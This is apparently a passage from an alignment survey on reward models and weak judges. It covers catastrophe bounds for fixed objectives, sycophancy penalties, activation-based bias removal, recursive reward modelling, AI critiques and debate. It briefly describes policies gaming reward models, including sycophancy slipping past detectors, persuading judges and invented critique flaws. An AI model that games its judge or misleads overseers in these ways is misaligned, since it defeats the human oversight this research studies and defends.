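Experiments with small models as judges may make the problem look milder than it is. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they have seen human misconceptions and habits of judgement many times, but they have had far less chance to learn the odd mistakes of a particular 0.5B model. Burns and colleagues warned that future models might find human errors easier to imitate. Experiments with a gold reward model leave the problem out.

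### A fixed objective and a very capable agent

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much an objective must convey about people's wishes before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. The objective scores outcomes, regardless of how the agent reaches them. A designer fixes it in advance, using comparisons or any other source. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the plan with the highest expected score.

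The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. A robot with an untrained network falls over and does little good or harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary objective is likely to rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. The safety threshold lies between these two levels of performance, and anything below it counts as catastrophic.

Call the threshold v, on a scale where true rewards run from −1 to 1. Let ε be a small number that reflects the result of skilfully pursuing an arbitrary objective (its average true reward plus half a standard deviation). Consider how likely a capable agent would be to achieve each possible outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, and let q be the highest of these probabilities. To keep expected performance at v or above, the objective must carry at least

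(1/q) · KL(v ‖ ε)

bits of information about the true reward. The KL term compares two coins that land heads with probabilities v and ε.

With v = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the KL term is about 4 bits. If q is one in a million, the objective needs about 4 million bits. A comparison conveys at most one bit, so a designer with no other source of information would need at least 4 million comparisons. Skywork's 26 million pairs could in principle be enough. If q were one in a billion, the minimum would be 4 billion comparisons.

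The factor 1/q arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. Identifying one safe outcome helps little if the agent almost certainly can't reach it. The objective has to rank a safe outcome highest among whichever outcomes turn out to be possible, which requires information about a huge number of alternatives.

This result depends on the strong assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. It also assumes that whether the agent can bring about an outcome is unrelated to how good that outcome is. A second theorem allows rewards to be equal within known groups of outcomes, but still treats the groups as unrelated. Real reward models generalise much more flexibly. The bound also counts information from any source, and a reward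 model built on a pretrained language model already contains a lot of information about what people value. The figure of 4 million is therefore not an estimate of how many comparisons a developer needs.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves a related result, that for any degree of error, some objective with that much error is catastrophic. It adds that the objective in the proof is unnatural, and that the theorem doesn't show how likely training is to produce such an objective.

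Aouad and colleagues use a similar set-up but find a ceiling on the gain instead of a catastrophe, because their starting policy picks answers without regard to quality. Pursuing a meaningless objective is therefore no worse on average than following that policy. Marklund and colleagues assume that doing nothing skilful is much better than skilfully pursuing a meaningless objective. That assumption seems right for an agent with access to a power grid, but much less so for a model that writes film reviews.

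Limited optimisation can still be useful. Marklund and colleagues prove that, if some harmless policies are better than others, then even with very little information some objective improves on the harmless baseline, provided a penalty keeps the agent close enough to its starting behaviour. The KL penalty in preference training has the same form, so a developer can keep an old reward model longer by allowing the new policy to move less, though this gives up some of what the new policy could achieve. Marklund and colleagues also suggest continually updating the objective as people see what the agent does, which means collecting new judgements and gradually replacing the old reward model.

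### Correcting the old reward model

If a developer knows which error a reward model makes, the simplest remedy is to subtract that error from the reward. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest change that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs is a penalty on agreeing answers. In the example where agreement adds 0.5 to the reward, the penalty is 0.5 and the rate of agreement stays at 20%. The penalty makes an old reward model reusable, but the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and a capable policy may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

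Fein and colleagues correct errors inside the reward model. They find the direction in its internal activations that separates, for example, long answers from short ones, and remove the activations' component along that direction before the model computes a score. This reduced biases related to length, answer order and expressions of uncertainty without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It did not work well for sycophancy, which doesn't seem to correspond to a single direction. Neither correction helps with errors that nobody has noticed.

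### Helping the judge

The other approach is to make the judge more capable. Most such methods produce new judgements, so they replace the old reward model even when parts of it remain useful.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, which works in stages. People train assistants on tasks they can judge, then use those assistants to help them judge harder tasks. An old reward model can still be used at the stage it was trained for, but each new stage needs new comparisons.

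OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) was an early test of a related idea, splitting up tasks. The model summarised short sections, then summarised the summaries, so labellers could judge most steps without reading the book. People who had read the books gave the best model's summaries 6 out of 7 only 5% of the time, while human-written summaries averaged about 6. Errors can also build up across steps. If a judgement depends on ten steps that are each right 95% of the time, all ten are right only about 60% of the time.

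AI-written critiques point out possible flaws before a person decides. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found that reviewers preferred a model's critiques of code to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. The model's critiques also included some invented problems, which could mislead a judge who can't check them. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested such assistance on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here. A developer can reuse old comparisons by showing judges the same pairs again with critiques attached, but the old reward model then needs retraining because it has learned only from the unaided choices.

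In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using QuALITY passages that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Accuracy was 88% for human judges with a debate and 60% without one. For model judges, it was 76% with a debate and 48% without. Debaters have a reason to expose evidence their opponent invents, but there was no opponent when Wen and colleagues trained a single model to convince a judge. The judges in the debates lacked information more than ability, however. A quotation can settle a question about a story, but a judge who can't follow either side's argument about a long proof may still miss a flaw in it. Debate produces new labels, so it replaces the old reward model's verdicts.

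A developer can also use the old comparisons to train a new reward model that reasons before it scores, which requires no extra human work. Longer reasoning should help most with errors that the judge could find given more time. It can't supply knowledge that the judge lacks, and the comparisons still contain the labellers' mistakes. Raychev and colleagues' 8B policy peaked early under a 4B thinking judge, which is discouraging, but the task was creative writing, which has few errors that reasoning can expose. A fairer test would use proofs or programs in which a larger policy's mistakes are hard to see but possible to check.
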